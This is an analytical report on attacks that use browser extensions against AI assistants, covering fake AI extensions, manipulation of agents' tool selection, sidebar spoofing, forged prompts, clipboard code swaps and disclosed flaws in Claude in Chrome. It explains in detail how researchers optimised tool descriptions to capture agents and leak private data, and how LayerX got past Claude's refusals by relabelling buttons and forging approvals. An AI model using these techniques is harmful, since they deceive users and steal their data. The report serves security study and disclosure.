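### The study of 5,551 AI-themed extensions

Seetharam and colleagues, who work at Palo Alto Networks, also tried to find malicious extensions systematically. They collected 5,551 extensions released on the Chrome Web Store between January 1 and September 15, 2025, all with AI-related keywords in the name or description. They then looked for several kinds of warning sign:

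- In the store listing, they checked the developer's record, the extension's age, its number of users and any vague or misleading description.
- In the code, they looked for deliberate obscurity, powerful browser features and attempts to download more code.
- In network traffic, they looked for contact with newly registered or disreputable domains, and for regular messages to a server that might be giving instructions.
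- While the extension ran, they watched for redirected traffic, unauthorised changes to web pages and the transfer of private data.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An extension may have few users because it is new, and developers often compress their code to make it smaller. The researchers therefore used combinations of signs to choose candidates, which they reviewed by hand. They found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had previously reported. They added 187 from earlier publications, for a total of 341, and identified 29 of these as related to generative AI.

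The origin of the 29 is not entirely clear. In one passage they are part of the full set of 341, and in another they all belong to the 154 new finds. The published list has 30 entries, 18 from earlier disclosures and 12 from the researchers' own work, which fits the first description better.

The attackers' motives varied. "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", with about 350 installations, copied DeepSeek's design and passed questions to the real DeepSeek service, so it worked as promised. Its first two versions were harmless. A later version began contacting a known malicious server and scrambled an 8,000-line file again, which made the change harder to spot. "Chat AI for Chrome" sent the user's searches through its own site and then to Yahoo.

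"Photoroom AI Photo Editor" borrowed the name of a popular photo application but had few features. After installation, it showed a false message that the user's version of Chrome did not support the extension, with a button to download a different browser. The operators of this advertising fraud earned a commission for each person who installed that browser, so they did not need to steal conversations.

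The case against "Supersonic AI", an email assistant with 26 users, is less clear. It sent whole email threads to its developer's server when the user asked for a reply, and it sent each message the user opened in order to summarise it. In a test by Seetharam and colleagues, one of the opened messages contained a LinkedIn login code. They treat this as theft, but an assistant that writes summaries on a remote server has to send the messages there, and they do not show that anyone misused the code. They also suspected that the extension's five-star reviews were fake, which is a reason for distrust but not proof of theft.

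Researchers differ on which extensions count as malicious. DomainTools' *Deceptive Browser Extensions within the Google Store* (2025) examined "DeepSeek AI Chat", which sent the entire conversation to a third party with every new message. It also directed satisfied users to the store's review page and unhappy ones to a private form. DomainTools called the branding misleading but found no "overtly malicious behavior" in the group of extensions it studied. Seetharam and colleagues list this extension and three others from the same investigation as malicious.

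Ten more entries came from an investigation into how attackers compromised Cyberhaven, a legitimate extension. Some of those ten may also have been legitimate extensions that attackers took over. If so, users were right about who had made them, and the failure was in the security of the developers' accounts.

Dividing 154 by 5,551 gives 2.8%, but this rate describes only what one method found among new extensions with certain keywords. The Chrome Web Store has as many as 180,000 extensions. The keywords also matched products with little connection to AI, including one that changes the mouse pointer to a Pokémon design. Because the study had no matching sample of other extensions, it cannot show whether AI-themed extensions are more dangerous than the rest.

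A few operators can also greatly affect the count. The photo editor belonged to a campaign of at least 68 similar extensions, and the Pokémon pointer to one of 75. Seetharam and colleagues do not say how many of these are among the 154. If most of them are, two campaigns account for nearly all the new finds, and the total reflects how often those operators copied their own work more than how many criminals were active.

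The method probably also missed some extensions. LayerX's "AI Sidebar" appeared in the store on February 20, 2025, during the study period, and had "AI" in its name, but it is not among the 30 extensions the researchers list. Either their sample did not include it or they did not recognise it as malicious, although it was a copy of an extension that Google had removed two weeks earlier.

The figure of 29 out of 341 cannot be used as a rate either, because more than half of the 341 came from other people's reports, which reflect what those researchers chose to investigate. The number of extensions also doesn't indicate the number of victims. The study counts "Supersonic AI", which had 26 users, as one extension, while one of the AITOPIA copies had over 600,000 users.

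AI products are only one of several kinds of bait. *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026) describes 319 extensions that posed as ordinary document and web search tools and sent people's searches through their operators' servers. Together, they had almost 15 times as many users as the two AITOPIA copies.

### AI agents that choose a tool for themselves

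AI browsers, like people, may choose an extension by its name. In its analysis of the AITOPIA copies, Microsoft reports cases in which AI browsers downloaded them without the user's explicit approval. It takes this as a sign of how convincing the names and descriptions were. Microsoft does not name the browsers, say how often this happened or explain how the downloads got past the usual request for consent.

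Researchers have studied a similar choice in AI agents that use tools, which are functions or online services the agent can call, such as a weather lookup. *ToolTweak* (2025) notes that a model usually chooses between tools by reading their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. The tool's publisher writes all of this text, just as an extension's developer writes its store listing.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it. The researchers took requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that did the same thing and had the same name except for a number at the end. They then edited one of the two descriptions. Models tend to prefer whichever tool is listed first, so the researchers ran each test in both orders. With two models,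 GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 516 test cases for each edit.

The table shows the ratio of each model's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the original. A ratio of 1 means the edit made no difference.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that Google developed the tool | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Says that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.31 | 1.06 |
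| Says that someone actively maintains the tool | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Says that the tool is the most effective and asks the model to use it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Combines several of these edits with a longer text and an example | 12.19 | 11.22 |

A famous company's name influenced GPT-4.1 but had almost no effect on Qwen. Simple self-praise worked far better on both. In a wider comparison of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini responded especially strongly to its own maker's name. It correctly used the tool that claimed to be trusted by OpenAI 76.0% of the time and the original tool 8.8% of the time. Faghih and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may strengthen these preferences, but they have too few reasoning models to test the idea.

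The two tools in this experiment were identical, so no model made a harmful choice. The results show that a description can influence a model's choice between equally good tools, but not whether a false claim could make it choose a worse one. The company names were in the descriptions, so the experiment did not test the effect of a brand in the tool's name.

In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested malicious tools. They used a language model to write names, descriptions and lists of inputs for such a tool, and scored each version by how often agents chose it, with a bonus if it improved on the version it came from. The model then wrote variations on the highest-scoring versions, and the process was repeated. The text contained no hidden commands and looked like an ordinary description.

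The researchers tested the malicious tools on four models in ten simulated settings, such as IT operations and investment management. Each agent had an invented user's personal details and instructions not to disclose them. The attack succeeded in 81–95% of cases. The agents gave private information to the malicious tool and still completed the original task almost as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Because the researchers changed the tool's name, description and inputs together, we can't tell how much the name contributed.

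An agent with thousands of tools cannot read every description, so a search program first draws up a shortlist. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that uses a malicious tool with a two-part description. The first part resembles likely user requests, which gets the tool onto the shortlist, and the second leads the model to choose it. The researchers assumed that an attacker could not see or query the target system, so they developed the text on substitute models.

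Researchers tested eight models with two collections of tools, one of 199 and the other of 9,650. For each collection, they chose seven tasks and wrote 100 versions of each request. Without an attack, the models picked a suitable tool in 87–100% of cases. When the researchers added one malicious entry, the models chose it in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model, the collection and which of two methods was used to write the entry's text. With the more successful method, GPT-4o chose the malicious entry 96% of the time from the small collection and 85% from the large one. A plain written order to select the tool worked on GPT-4o in only 4% and 27% of cases, respectively.

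The attack worked best when the description had both parts. In one set of tests on GPT-4o, the part written for the search program always put the tool on the shortlist, but on its own it led the model to choose the tool only 5% of the time. The model chose the tool 63% of the time with the persuasive part alone and 99% with both. Shi and colleagues wrote the tool's name by hand without trying to optimise it, so their results, too, are mainly about descriptions.

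These three experiments tested agent tools, not browser extensions. No published test seems to have had a browser assistant choose between real and fake extensions in a store. The closest is probably *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), in which planted comments on a web page often led four commercial browser agents to recommend the attacker's listing. In the three experiments, the agent also already had access to the tools, whereas an extension has to be installed first, normally with the user's consent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

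The evidence is more direct for agent skills, like those in the skills.sh campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how an attacker can register a skill under a name close to that of a popular one, because neither users nor agents verify the publisher's identity before choosing. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) surveys malicious skills already in public circulation and attributes 54.1% of them to a single actor who used templates to impersonate brands.

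An AI agent may itself invent the name that an attacker uses. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models recommend skills nobody has made and repeat some of the invented names across many conversations. The researchers published a harmless skill under one of these names on GitHub. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recommended the skill as expected. When they told it to install its recommendation, it searched GitHub, found their package and installed it. An attacker could do the same by registering an invented name first, without imitating any real product.

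## Extensions that fake the assistant's sidebar or rewrite the user's prompt

The AITOPIA copies provided their own chat sidebars, and OX Security found that they also stole conversations. An extension can also interfere with a genuine assistant that the user already has. It can deceive the user with a copy of the assistant's panel, or change the user's prompt before it reaches the real assistant, so that the model responds to text the user didn't write. Security companies demonstrated both methods in 2025, and university researchers tested a variation on volunteers, but none of the three was an attack on real users.

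### A copy of the sidebar

SquareX, a company that sells protection against malicious extensions, published AI Sidebar Spoofing on October 16, 2025. Its researchers built an extension that imitated the sidebar where Comet users ask the browser's assistant questions. They named the extension "AI Marketing Tool", but an attacker could present such an extension as almost anything, or take over a legitimate one.

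When the user opens a new tab, the extension draws its copy of the sidebar inside the web page. It sends the user's questions to a different model and shows the replies. According to Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing*, SquareX used Google's Gemini for this, so most answers were as good as a user would expect. The extension interfered only when a question touched on a subject the attacker had chosen, adding a harmful link or command to an otherwise correct answer.

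SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes three demonstrations:

- A user asked how to sell cryptocurrency held at the exchange Binance. The answer linked to a fake login page, which collected the user's password.
- A user asked for a file-sharing service. The recommended site sent the user to Google's real login page and then requested full access to their Gmail and Google Drive.
- A user asked how to install Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac. One command in the instructions gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

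The extension needed host permissions, which let it draw on the pages the user visited, and permission to store data in the browser. CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* (2025), which reprints SquareX's press release, compares these to the permissions of Grammarly and password managers. An extension can ask for access to one site or none, so Kaspersky is wrong to say that no extension works without access to every site, but requests for such access are common enough that few users would find one suspicious. Users would also see a warning only for the host permissions, since storage produces none, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a guide for people who work on the open-source code behind Chrome.

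The news site CyberInsider notes that the attack replaces the interface instead of manipulating the AI. Comet's model isn't deceived, because it never receives the question. Gemini isn't deceived either, because it answers whoever connects to it, in this case the attacker. SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack* adds that the attacker controls Gemini's settings and standing instructions. Even if Perplexity trained Comet's model to resist every hidden instruction on the web, this attack would be no harder.

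Limiting what the assistant can do is no more useful here. OpenAI launched Atlas the week after SquareX published its research, and SquareX soon showed that the attack worked there too. Atlas's agent could not download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. But SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers* points out that such restrictions have little effect when the user does these things on the fake assistant's advice.

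SquareX also reports successful tests on Brave, Edge and Firefox, and the press release also lists Safari. SquareX told Perplexity about the attack before publishing and received no reply. Perplexity's ability to prevent the attack is limited, since any extension with access to a page can draw a panel on it.

SquareX assumed that people would believe the panel and follow its advice, but did not test this. Its founder, Vivek Ramachandran, says that people "blindly follow AI-generated instructions". In November 2025 Kaspersky still described the attack as "only theoretical". That may have been true of exact copies of the Comet and Atlas sidebars, but "Gemini AI Sidebar" and related extensions had already been showing real users an imitation assistant for months.

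### Text that the user did not write

LayerX published the other method on July 7, 2025, under the name Man-in-the-Prompt. It depends on the chatbot's text box being part of the web page, as it is on the ChatGPT site. A content script on that page can then read what the user has typed, add to it, or enter and send a message of its own.

ChatGPT's servers then receive a message from the user's browser, in the user's signed-in session, and the model receives it as the user's prompt. Nothing in the message shows whether a person typed it or a script inserted it. "Forged prompt" describes this more accurately than LayerX's term, "prompt injection."

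The company that runs the chatbot can't easily protect the prompt box. According to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*, extensions have more privileges than the pages they run on and may override restrictions that a page sets. An assistant whose panel is part of the browser is easier to protect, although Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that extensions can manipulate some of these assistants too.

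LayerX demonstrated the method on two products, and both times the extension sent new prompts instead of editing the user's. In the ChatGPT demonstration, a server the researchers controlled sent a question to the extension, which opened ChatGPT in a background tab and submitted the question. The extension then sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat so that it didn't appear in the user's history.

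The other demonstration used Google Workspace's Gemini side panel, which Google had recently added to Gmail, Docs and other services for paying customers. The panel could search everything the user could open, including email, contacts, meeting summaries and files shared by colleagues. LayerX's extension could question the panel even after the user had closed it. An attacker could ask for a list of customers or a summary of calls without opening any files.

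LayerX says its extension had no special permissions. It probably used a content script, which needs no host permission. The user would still see a warning such as "Read and change your data on google.com", because Chrome presents a content script's pages in the same way as host permissions, according to Chromium's FAQ. If an extension could read a page with no grant of any kind, Chromium would treat that as a possible bug in the browser.

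LayerX is right that the extension needs no special permissions, but it can still access the pages where its content scripts run. LayerX's warning that risk scores would miss such an extension applies to tools that check only the permissions listed in the manifest. A tool that also checked where content scripts run would detect that this one ran on ChatGPT.

The warning at installation offers less protection against an extension the user already has. After an update, Chrome disables the extension and asks the user again only if the new version triggers a new warning. An extension that can already change every page could start sending prompts to ChatGPT after an update without Chrome asking the user again. Some legitimate extensions also need this ability. LayerX names Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder, which store prompts and insert them into chatbots for the user.

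LayerX's estimates of the danger should be treated with caution. The title of its post says that billions could be affected, but the underlying figures count visits to chatbot sites, including five billion a month to ChatGPT, and one person makes many visits. It also reports that 99% of people in large organisations have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten, but these figures don't measure how many have a malicious one. LayerX also lists Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek as vulnerable, which is plausible because their text boxes are also parts of web pages, but it published demonstrations only for ChatGPT and Gemini. It expects the worst damage from companies' internal chatbots, which often hold confidential plans and treat every question as coming from a trusted employee, but it offers only an imagined scenario for these.

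### Code that changes when the user copies it

An extension can also tamper with the code a user copies, without changing the prompt or the displayed answer. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, tested this on people who used ChatGPT to write programs. The extension let the user's request go to ChatGPT as usual and sent a copy to the researchers' server, where a second model wrote a version of the program with a security flaw. The user saw ChatGPT's genuine answer, but when they pressed the button to copy the code, the extension put the flawed version on the clipboard, which they then pasted into their own work.

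The extension needed access to the clipboard and the ChatGPT page, and a connection to the attacker's server. This is much less access than SquareX's extension needed, because it covers one site instead of all sites. Here too, the attack deceived the user and not ChatGPT. The user's only mistake was to assume that the button would copy the code on the screen, which ChatGPT had in fact written.

Ryu and colleagues asked 13 people to complete two short tasks with ChatGPT while the extension was running. One was to store website comments in a database, and the other was to encrypt and decrypt text. Ten people submitted flawed code for both. The other three submitted sound code, but not because they had recognised the attack. One had typed everything by hand, another thought the clipboard still held a previous participant's work, and the researchers attributed the third case to a shortcoming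 of the extension.

A pilot study with an earlier version of the extension had very different results. Of 22 people, two submitted flawed code for both tasks and three for one. The researchers blame the extension's design for 14 of the 22 results, but they class four people as resilient. Two of the four realised that the copy button was supplying different code, one after comparing the copied text with the text on the screen.

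The researchers left the pilot out of their main results because they had since improved the extension. That is reasonable for judging the finished version, but the improvements may not be the only reason nobody in the second group caught it. Everyone in the pilot was a master's or doctoral student, while seven of the 13 later participants were undergraduates.

The study also had no group that used ChatGPT without an attack, which matters because ChatGPT sometimes writes insecure code on its own. In the researchers' separate tests, it did so for at least three of the 13 types of flaw they examined. However, 17 of the 22 people in the pilot submitted sound code for both tasks, which suggests that ChatGPT usually handled these tasks well and that the extension caused most of the flaws in the main study.

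The same researchers tested a version of the attack that needs no extension. ChatGPT has a setting called Custom Instructions, which adds a user's stated preferences to each of their prompts. An attacker with a stolen password can forge prompts by writing instructions there, and in June 2025 ChatGPT did not notify users of such changes. Seven of eight participants submitted flawed code for both tasks. All eight were from the pilot stage. The researchers kept this pilot because the attack had worked consistently but set aside the one that failed, which makes the results as a whole look stronger.

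The tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A newer model might more often refuse instructions to write insecure code, or warn the user about them, which would weaken the attack through the account settings. It would not affect the extension attack, because the flawed code there came from the attacker's own model, and a very small one with 3 billion parameters was good enough.

### What the assistant adds to a malicious extension

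An extension that can read and change every page can do great harm without any AI, so these demonstrations may show an old danger in a new setting rather than a new one. Chromium's developers say the browser is working as intended when an extension reads passwords or email on sites the user gave it access to. SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports that Google similarly told LayerX it did not consider Man-in-the-Prompt a software vulnerability. LayerX agreed, and attributes the weakness to how little privilege an extension needs to reach a chatbot.

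Recent attacks on real users support the objection. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, August 2026) described extensions that emptied cryptocurrency wallets and stole login details. SquareX's Binance demonstration led to the same kind of loss but took more steps. Its extension had access to the pages the user visited, so it could have read the password on the real Binance site or changed a link there. The fake assistant's only advantage was timing, because the user had just asked where to go.

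Taking control of the computer is harder because an extension normally can't run commands outside the browser. It has to persuade the user to run them, and criminals have managed that without an assistant. Microsoft (2026) described CrashFix, an attack on real users that it identified in January. People who searched for an ad blocker saw an advertisement that led to a copy of uBlock Origin Lite, a well-known blocker, in the official Chrome Web Store. The copy later crashed their browser on purpose and showed a false security warning with repair instructions. Users who followed the instructions ran the attackers' command.

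According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious Chrome Extension Crashes Browser in ClickFix Variant ‘CrashFix’*, the extension waited an hour before crashing the browser, so that users would not connect it with the crashes. The attackers then installed remote-control software only on computers that belonged to a company network.

CrashFix had to invent an emergency, whereas in SquareX's Homebrew demonstration the user had asked for a command and expected to run one. The fake assistant ought to be more persuasive for that reason, but nobody has compared the two. Criminals do seem to think that an assistant's name is worth using. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing*, reports that attackers created a customised chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the genuine ChatGPT site. It sent people to a fake security check, which asked them to run a harmful command.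 This attack used no extension and relied on people's trust in ChatGPT and its web address.

In SquareX's file-sharing demonstration, the attacker gained access that continues after the user removes the extension. An extension with access to Gmail can read the mailbox only while it is installed, but permission granted through Google's login page goes to the attacker's site and lasts until the user finds and revokes it in their account settings. However, an extension could send the user to the same page by changing an ordinary link, so this attack too depends little on the assistant.

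The ChatGPT version of Man-in-the-Prompt adds little to an extension's powers. An extension with access to the ChatGPT page can already copy conversations, as the AITOPIA imitations did with real users' chats. Asking ChatGPT questions saves the attacker from searching through old chats. The attacker would gain more if the user had connected ChatGPT to a mailbox or a file store, but LayerX did not test this.

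In EviLLM, the attacker's model writes a flawed version of the code to fit each request. An extension could tamper with code copied from any website, and CrashFix also placed its command on the clipboard, but a fixed piece of code would look out of place in most programs. The screen still shows the genuine answer, so the user has no reason to check what they have pasted. The damage can also spread to everyone who uses the finished program.

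The objection is weakest against the Gemini demonstration. Suppose a user gives an extension access only to Gmail. The same-origin policy keeps the extension's content script from reading the user's files in Google Drive, which is a different origin. But the Gemini panel in Gmail can open those files, and it responds to any prompt entered in its box, including one from the extension. This makes the panel a confused deputy. LayerX does not state which sites its extension could reach, and an extension with access to all of Google's services would gain mainly speed. The Gmail-only extension would break none of Chrome's rules, because it would only change a page it had permission to change. The user would have been warned about access to Gmail, but the extension could also steal documents from Drive.

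## Claude in Chrome and its trust in the claude.ai address

The Gemini demonstration suggested that an extension could use an assistant to reach sites beyond its own permissions. Researchers have since shown this more fully on Claude in Chrome. Because Claude in Chrome is an extension, Chrome isolates its side panel from web pages and other extensions, so a content script can't type into the panel as it can into ChatGPT's text box. But Anthropic had given its own website, claude.ai, a way to send prompts to the panel. Three security companies found ways to misuse that connection, the first in December 2025 and the others in April and May 2026. All three were demonstrations, and none of the published accounts mentions an attack on real users.

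An extension's manifest can list the websites allowed to send it messages. When a message arrives, Chrome gives the extension the origin of the page that sent it. The developer decides which origins to accept and which actions a message can trigger. Anthropic used this feature to introduce new users to Claude in Chrome. A page on its website could pass a sample task to the extension, and Claude would carry it out as if the user had typed it.

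### ShadowPrompt

Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers on December 18, 2025, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*. Eight days later Koi, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, reported the first flaw. Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, published in March 2026, explains that the extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai, meaning any hostname ending in ".claude.ai". The same-origin policy is stricter because it treats each subdomain as a separate origin.

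One subdomain hosted software from Arkose Labs, a company that supplies Anthropic's CAPTCHA tests. An old version of one component was still online there. It accepted text from any website and ran code hidden in that text, a flaw called cross-site scripting that the current version didn't have.

An attacker's page could load the old component in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude a prompt. The user only had to visit the page. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a token that gave lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts, and no confirmation appeared. Koi says the same method could have sent email in the user's name or exported their chats with AI models.

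A hostile website can normally influence only what an assistant reads. Here it could also send instructions through a channel meant for the vendor, so the attack was a forged prompt even though it started from a web page.

Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On January 15, 2026, it released a version of the extension that accepted messages only from https://claude.ai, matching the browser's definition of an origin. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions were still at risk while the faulty component stayed online. Koi told Arkose Labs about the component on February 3, and Arkose Labs fixed it on February 19. Either fix alone would stop the attack, but only Arkose Labs' fix protected people who had not updated the extension.

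When Koi published its findings, it said the extension had more than 3 million users, so fewer may have been at risk before the January fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that other companies' code on a firm's subdomain inherits the trust given to the firm's own domain, as do builds that nobody deleted.

### ClaudeBleed

After January, the extension could verify that a message came from claude.ai, but not whose script had sent it. On April 27, 2026, LayerX reported that another extension could exploit this flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed. An extension with a content script on claude.ai can run code there as part of the page, and Chrome reports that code's messages as coming from claude.ai. Like Koi, LayerX used the message type meant for onboarding new users. Anthropic's first fix had reduced the number of addresses that could send such messages but had not limited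 their contents.

LayerX demonstrated four actions that Claude carried out on its extension's orders:

- It opened a file named "Top Secret" in the user's Google Drive and shared it with an outsider.
- It copied source code from a private repository on GitHub.
- It sent an email from the user's account.
- It summarised the last five emails in the inbox, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

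LayerX stresses that its extension had no special permissions. As with Man-in-the-Prompt, the user would probably still have seen a warning about access to one site, in this case claude.ai. But nothing in that warning would have suggested that the extension could reach Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub.

Chrome delivered the messages as Anthropic's manifest specified, so the mistake was Anthropic's for giving them too much authority. LayerX says the flaw "effectively breaks" Chrome's security model for extensions, but Chrome still kept the side panel isolated. LayerX's extension could not read Claude's replies, so the researchers had to judge whether a command had worked by its visible effects.

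Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but the extension did not bind each approval to a specific action, so LayerX could supply approvals in the user's place. Claude also consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX got past such refusals by altering the page Claude was looking at. It removed words such as "private" and "password", and relabelled a "Share" button as "Request feedback". When LayerX told Claude to click "Request feedback", Claude did so, and the button still shared the file.

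In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack*, Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold, calls this the most sophisticated part of the attack. He says Claude's actions "looked legitimate from the inside", so monitoring its prompts would not be enough to catch them.

The relabelling needed more access than LayerX's description suggests. A content script on claude.ai can't change a page on Google Drive, so the extension must also have had a script on Google Drive or used Claude to change the page. LayerX does not say which. With its own script on Google Drive, the extension could have read the user's open documents without Claude's help. The relabelling is still useful evidence about Claude's safeguards, because the owner of a hostile website controls the labels on it without an extension.

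On April 28, Anthropic replied that it already knew about the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that handled these messages. The May 6 release kept that part but added confirmations in the side panel, where another extension could not press the button for the user. This gave people some protection in the default mode, "Ask before acting". LayerX's attack still succeeded in the "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude worked without these confirmations.

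LayerX also found a way to open a separate panel that behaved much like "Act without asking", even if the user had chosen the default mode. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* reports that the user received no notice of the change. Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

### The forged click

Anthropic also stopped outside senders from giving Claude any text they liked. They could now only choose one of nine tasks whose wording was built into the extension. Three were practice tasks for new users, three used the websites DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three covered the user's Gmail, their calendar, and their latest Google document with its comments. This was a real improvement, because other extensions could no longer write their own prompts. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions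 access your Gmail* observes that Anthropic had not changed who could send a request.

On May 21, Manifold reported that another extension could start these tasks without the user. Claude's content script listens on claude.ai for a click on a button that opens the side panel with a task loaded. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Anthropic's code did not check this, so any extension with a script on claude.ai could imitate the click. The prompt that reached Claude was still Anthropic's own text.

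By default, the task waited in the panel until the user approved it, but with "Act without asking" switched on, Claude started at once. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. It got the same results with Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, because the fault was in the extension's code.

According to the security news site The Hacker News, Manifold demonstrated the click by manually running a few lines of code on claude.ai. An extension's script could do the same thing there, so Manifold did not need a working malicious extension.

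The severity scores may overstate what an attacker would gain from the click alone. The attacker can't write the task or see into the side panel, so having Claude read the inbox does not by itself reveal any email to them. But some of the tasks also take actions. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes one in which Claude looks for promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links.

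The flaw would be more dangerous combined with prompt injection. Zenity's attack on Claude began when a user asked Claude to summarize an inbox that contained a hostile email. A forged click could make Claude open the inbox without the user asking. The published accounts of Manifold's work do not mention a test of this combination.

Manifold also found that the side panel would start without confirmations if its internal address contained a particular setting. A red banner warned the user, but only after the session had begun. As far as Manifold could tell, only the extension itself could open the panel this way, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. LayerX had found a way to open a panel without confirmations in the version of May 6. Manifold tested a version two releases later and found no way to do so from outside the extension, which suggests that Anthropic had fixed the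 flaw, although neither company says so.

### Anthropic's account and the state of the fixes

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports the next day and later closed both. It said the forged click was part of the problem it was already tracking under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the report on the panel setting as informative, because only the extension used the setting, for tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended. That is reasonable as long as no other flaw gives an attacker access to the setting, but LayerX had found a similar flaw only weeks before.

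The Hacker News reports that Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before June 9. On July 7, Manifold checked version 1.0.80, eight releases after the version it had first tested, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News confirmed this in its own examination of that version. As of July 14, it had found no patch and no public response from Anthropic. Nobody outside the company could tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk.

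The current state of the fix is unclear. In an article of September 4, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance described ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed as closed. For ClaudeBleed, this contradicts what Anthropic had told Manifold, unless Anthropic had finished the fix in the meantime. No one appears to have published a test of the forged click on a version later than 1.0.80. Researchers had also found another way into the extension. The extension was one of five products in a demonstration that The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) covered later that month.

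Anthropic made the extension generally available on its paid plans in August 2026. The announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, reports that instructions hidden in web content almost never succeeded in the company's latest tests, but it does not mention any of the three disclosures. It describes a new classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks the action if they do not match.

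This is a sensible defence against a web page that diverts Claude from its task. It is less useful against a forged prompt, because the classifier would compare Claude's actions with the attacker's request. It could still stop some of what LayerX demonstrated, since Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the classifier also looks for signs of data theft.

In the guide, "Ask before acting" is now called "Manually approve", and "Act without asking" is now called "Skip all approvals". A third mode, "Automatically approve", relies on the classifier and asks the user only when necessary. It is the default in a newer version of the side panel, which subscribers on several plans already have.

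The new default affects Manifold's lower severity score, which assumed that the user had to approve a task before Claude read anything. If the forged click still works in the newer panel, many users now have an automatic check instead of that approval step. The check may well find nothing wrong, because Anthropic's preset Gmail task requires Claude to read the inbox.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* calls prompt injection the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser. It gives detailed advice about untrusted websites and sensitive accounts, but none about other extensions that can run scripts on claude.ai.

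### Origin, sender and user authorisation

ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed both showed that a message's origin identifies the site it came from but not who sent it. Even a known sender doesn't prove that the user approved the request. In Manifold's demonstration, Anthropic's own content script sent the message although the user had not asked for anything, and even a real click authorises only what the user understood it to do.

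In November 2026, Forever Security researcher Weizman argued in *ThisBash Escape* that signing in to an account does not prove authorisation. Weizman tested Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop program. Dispatch also accepted tasks from any signed-in session on claude.ai, so an extension running a script on that site could send a task in the user's name and have Claude run a program on the computer. Claude asked for confirmation in a web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve the request itself.

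Anthropic accepted this finding as valid but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). The researchers say the company planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. According to its help page in early November, some existing users could still keep the feature "for now". The researchers report no attacks on real users.

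### LayerX's proposed remedies

LayerX wrote its three proposed remedies for ClaudeBleed before Manifold published its finding. The remedies differ in how well they would work against each of the three flaws.

| Remedy | ShadowPrompt | ClaudeBleed | Forged click |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website signs its messages to the extension | Effective, if subdomains cannot obtain a signature | Weak, because another extension's script may obtain one | No effect, because Anthropic's own script sends the message |
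| The extension accepts messages only from named extensions, not from websites | Effective | Effective | No effect, because the click takes another route |
| Each approval covers one action and works only once | Helps only if Claude asks for confirmation | Stops forged approvals, but not misleading labels | Adds little in the default mode and nothing in "Act without asking" |

Signatures could keep out other websites, but they are a poor way to distinguish between two scripts on the same page. A script that runs as part of claude.ai can generally use anything the page's own code can, including a signing key. Anthropic could keep the key on its server, but the script could then request a signature through the user's signed-in session.

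A list of named extensions is a more reliable check on the sender, because Chrome itself identifies the extension that sends a message. However, the list would block all direct messages from claude.ai, because claude.ai is a website. That would be close to what Anthropic promised on April 28. If Anthropic still wanted its website to start tasks, the website would have to go through Claude's content script, the route Manifold used.

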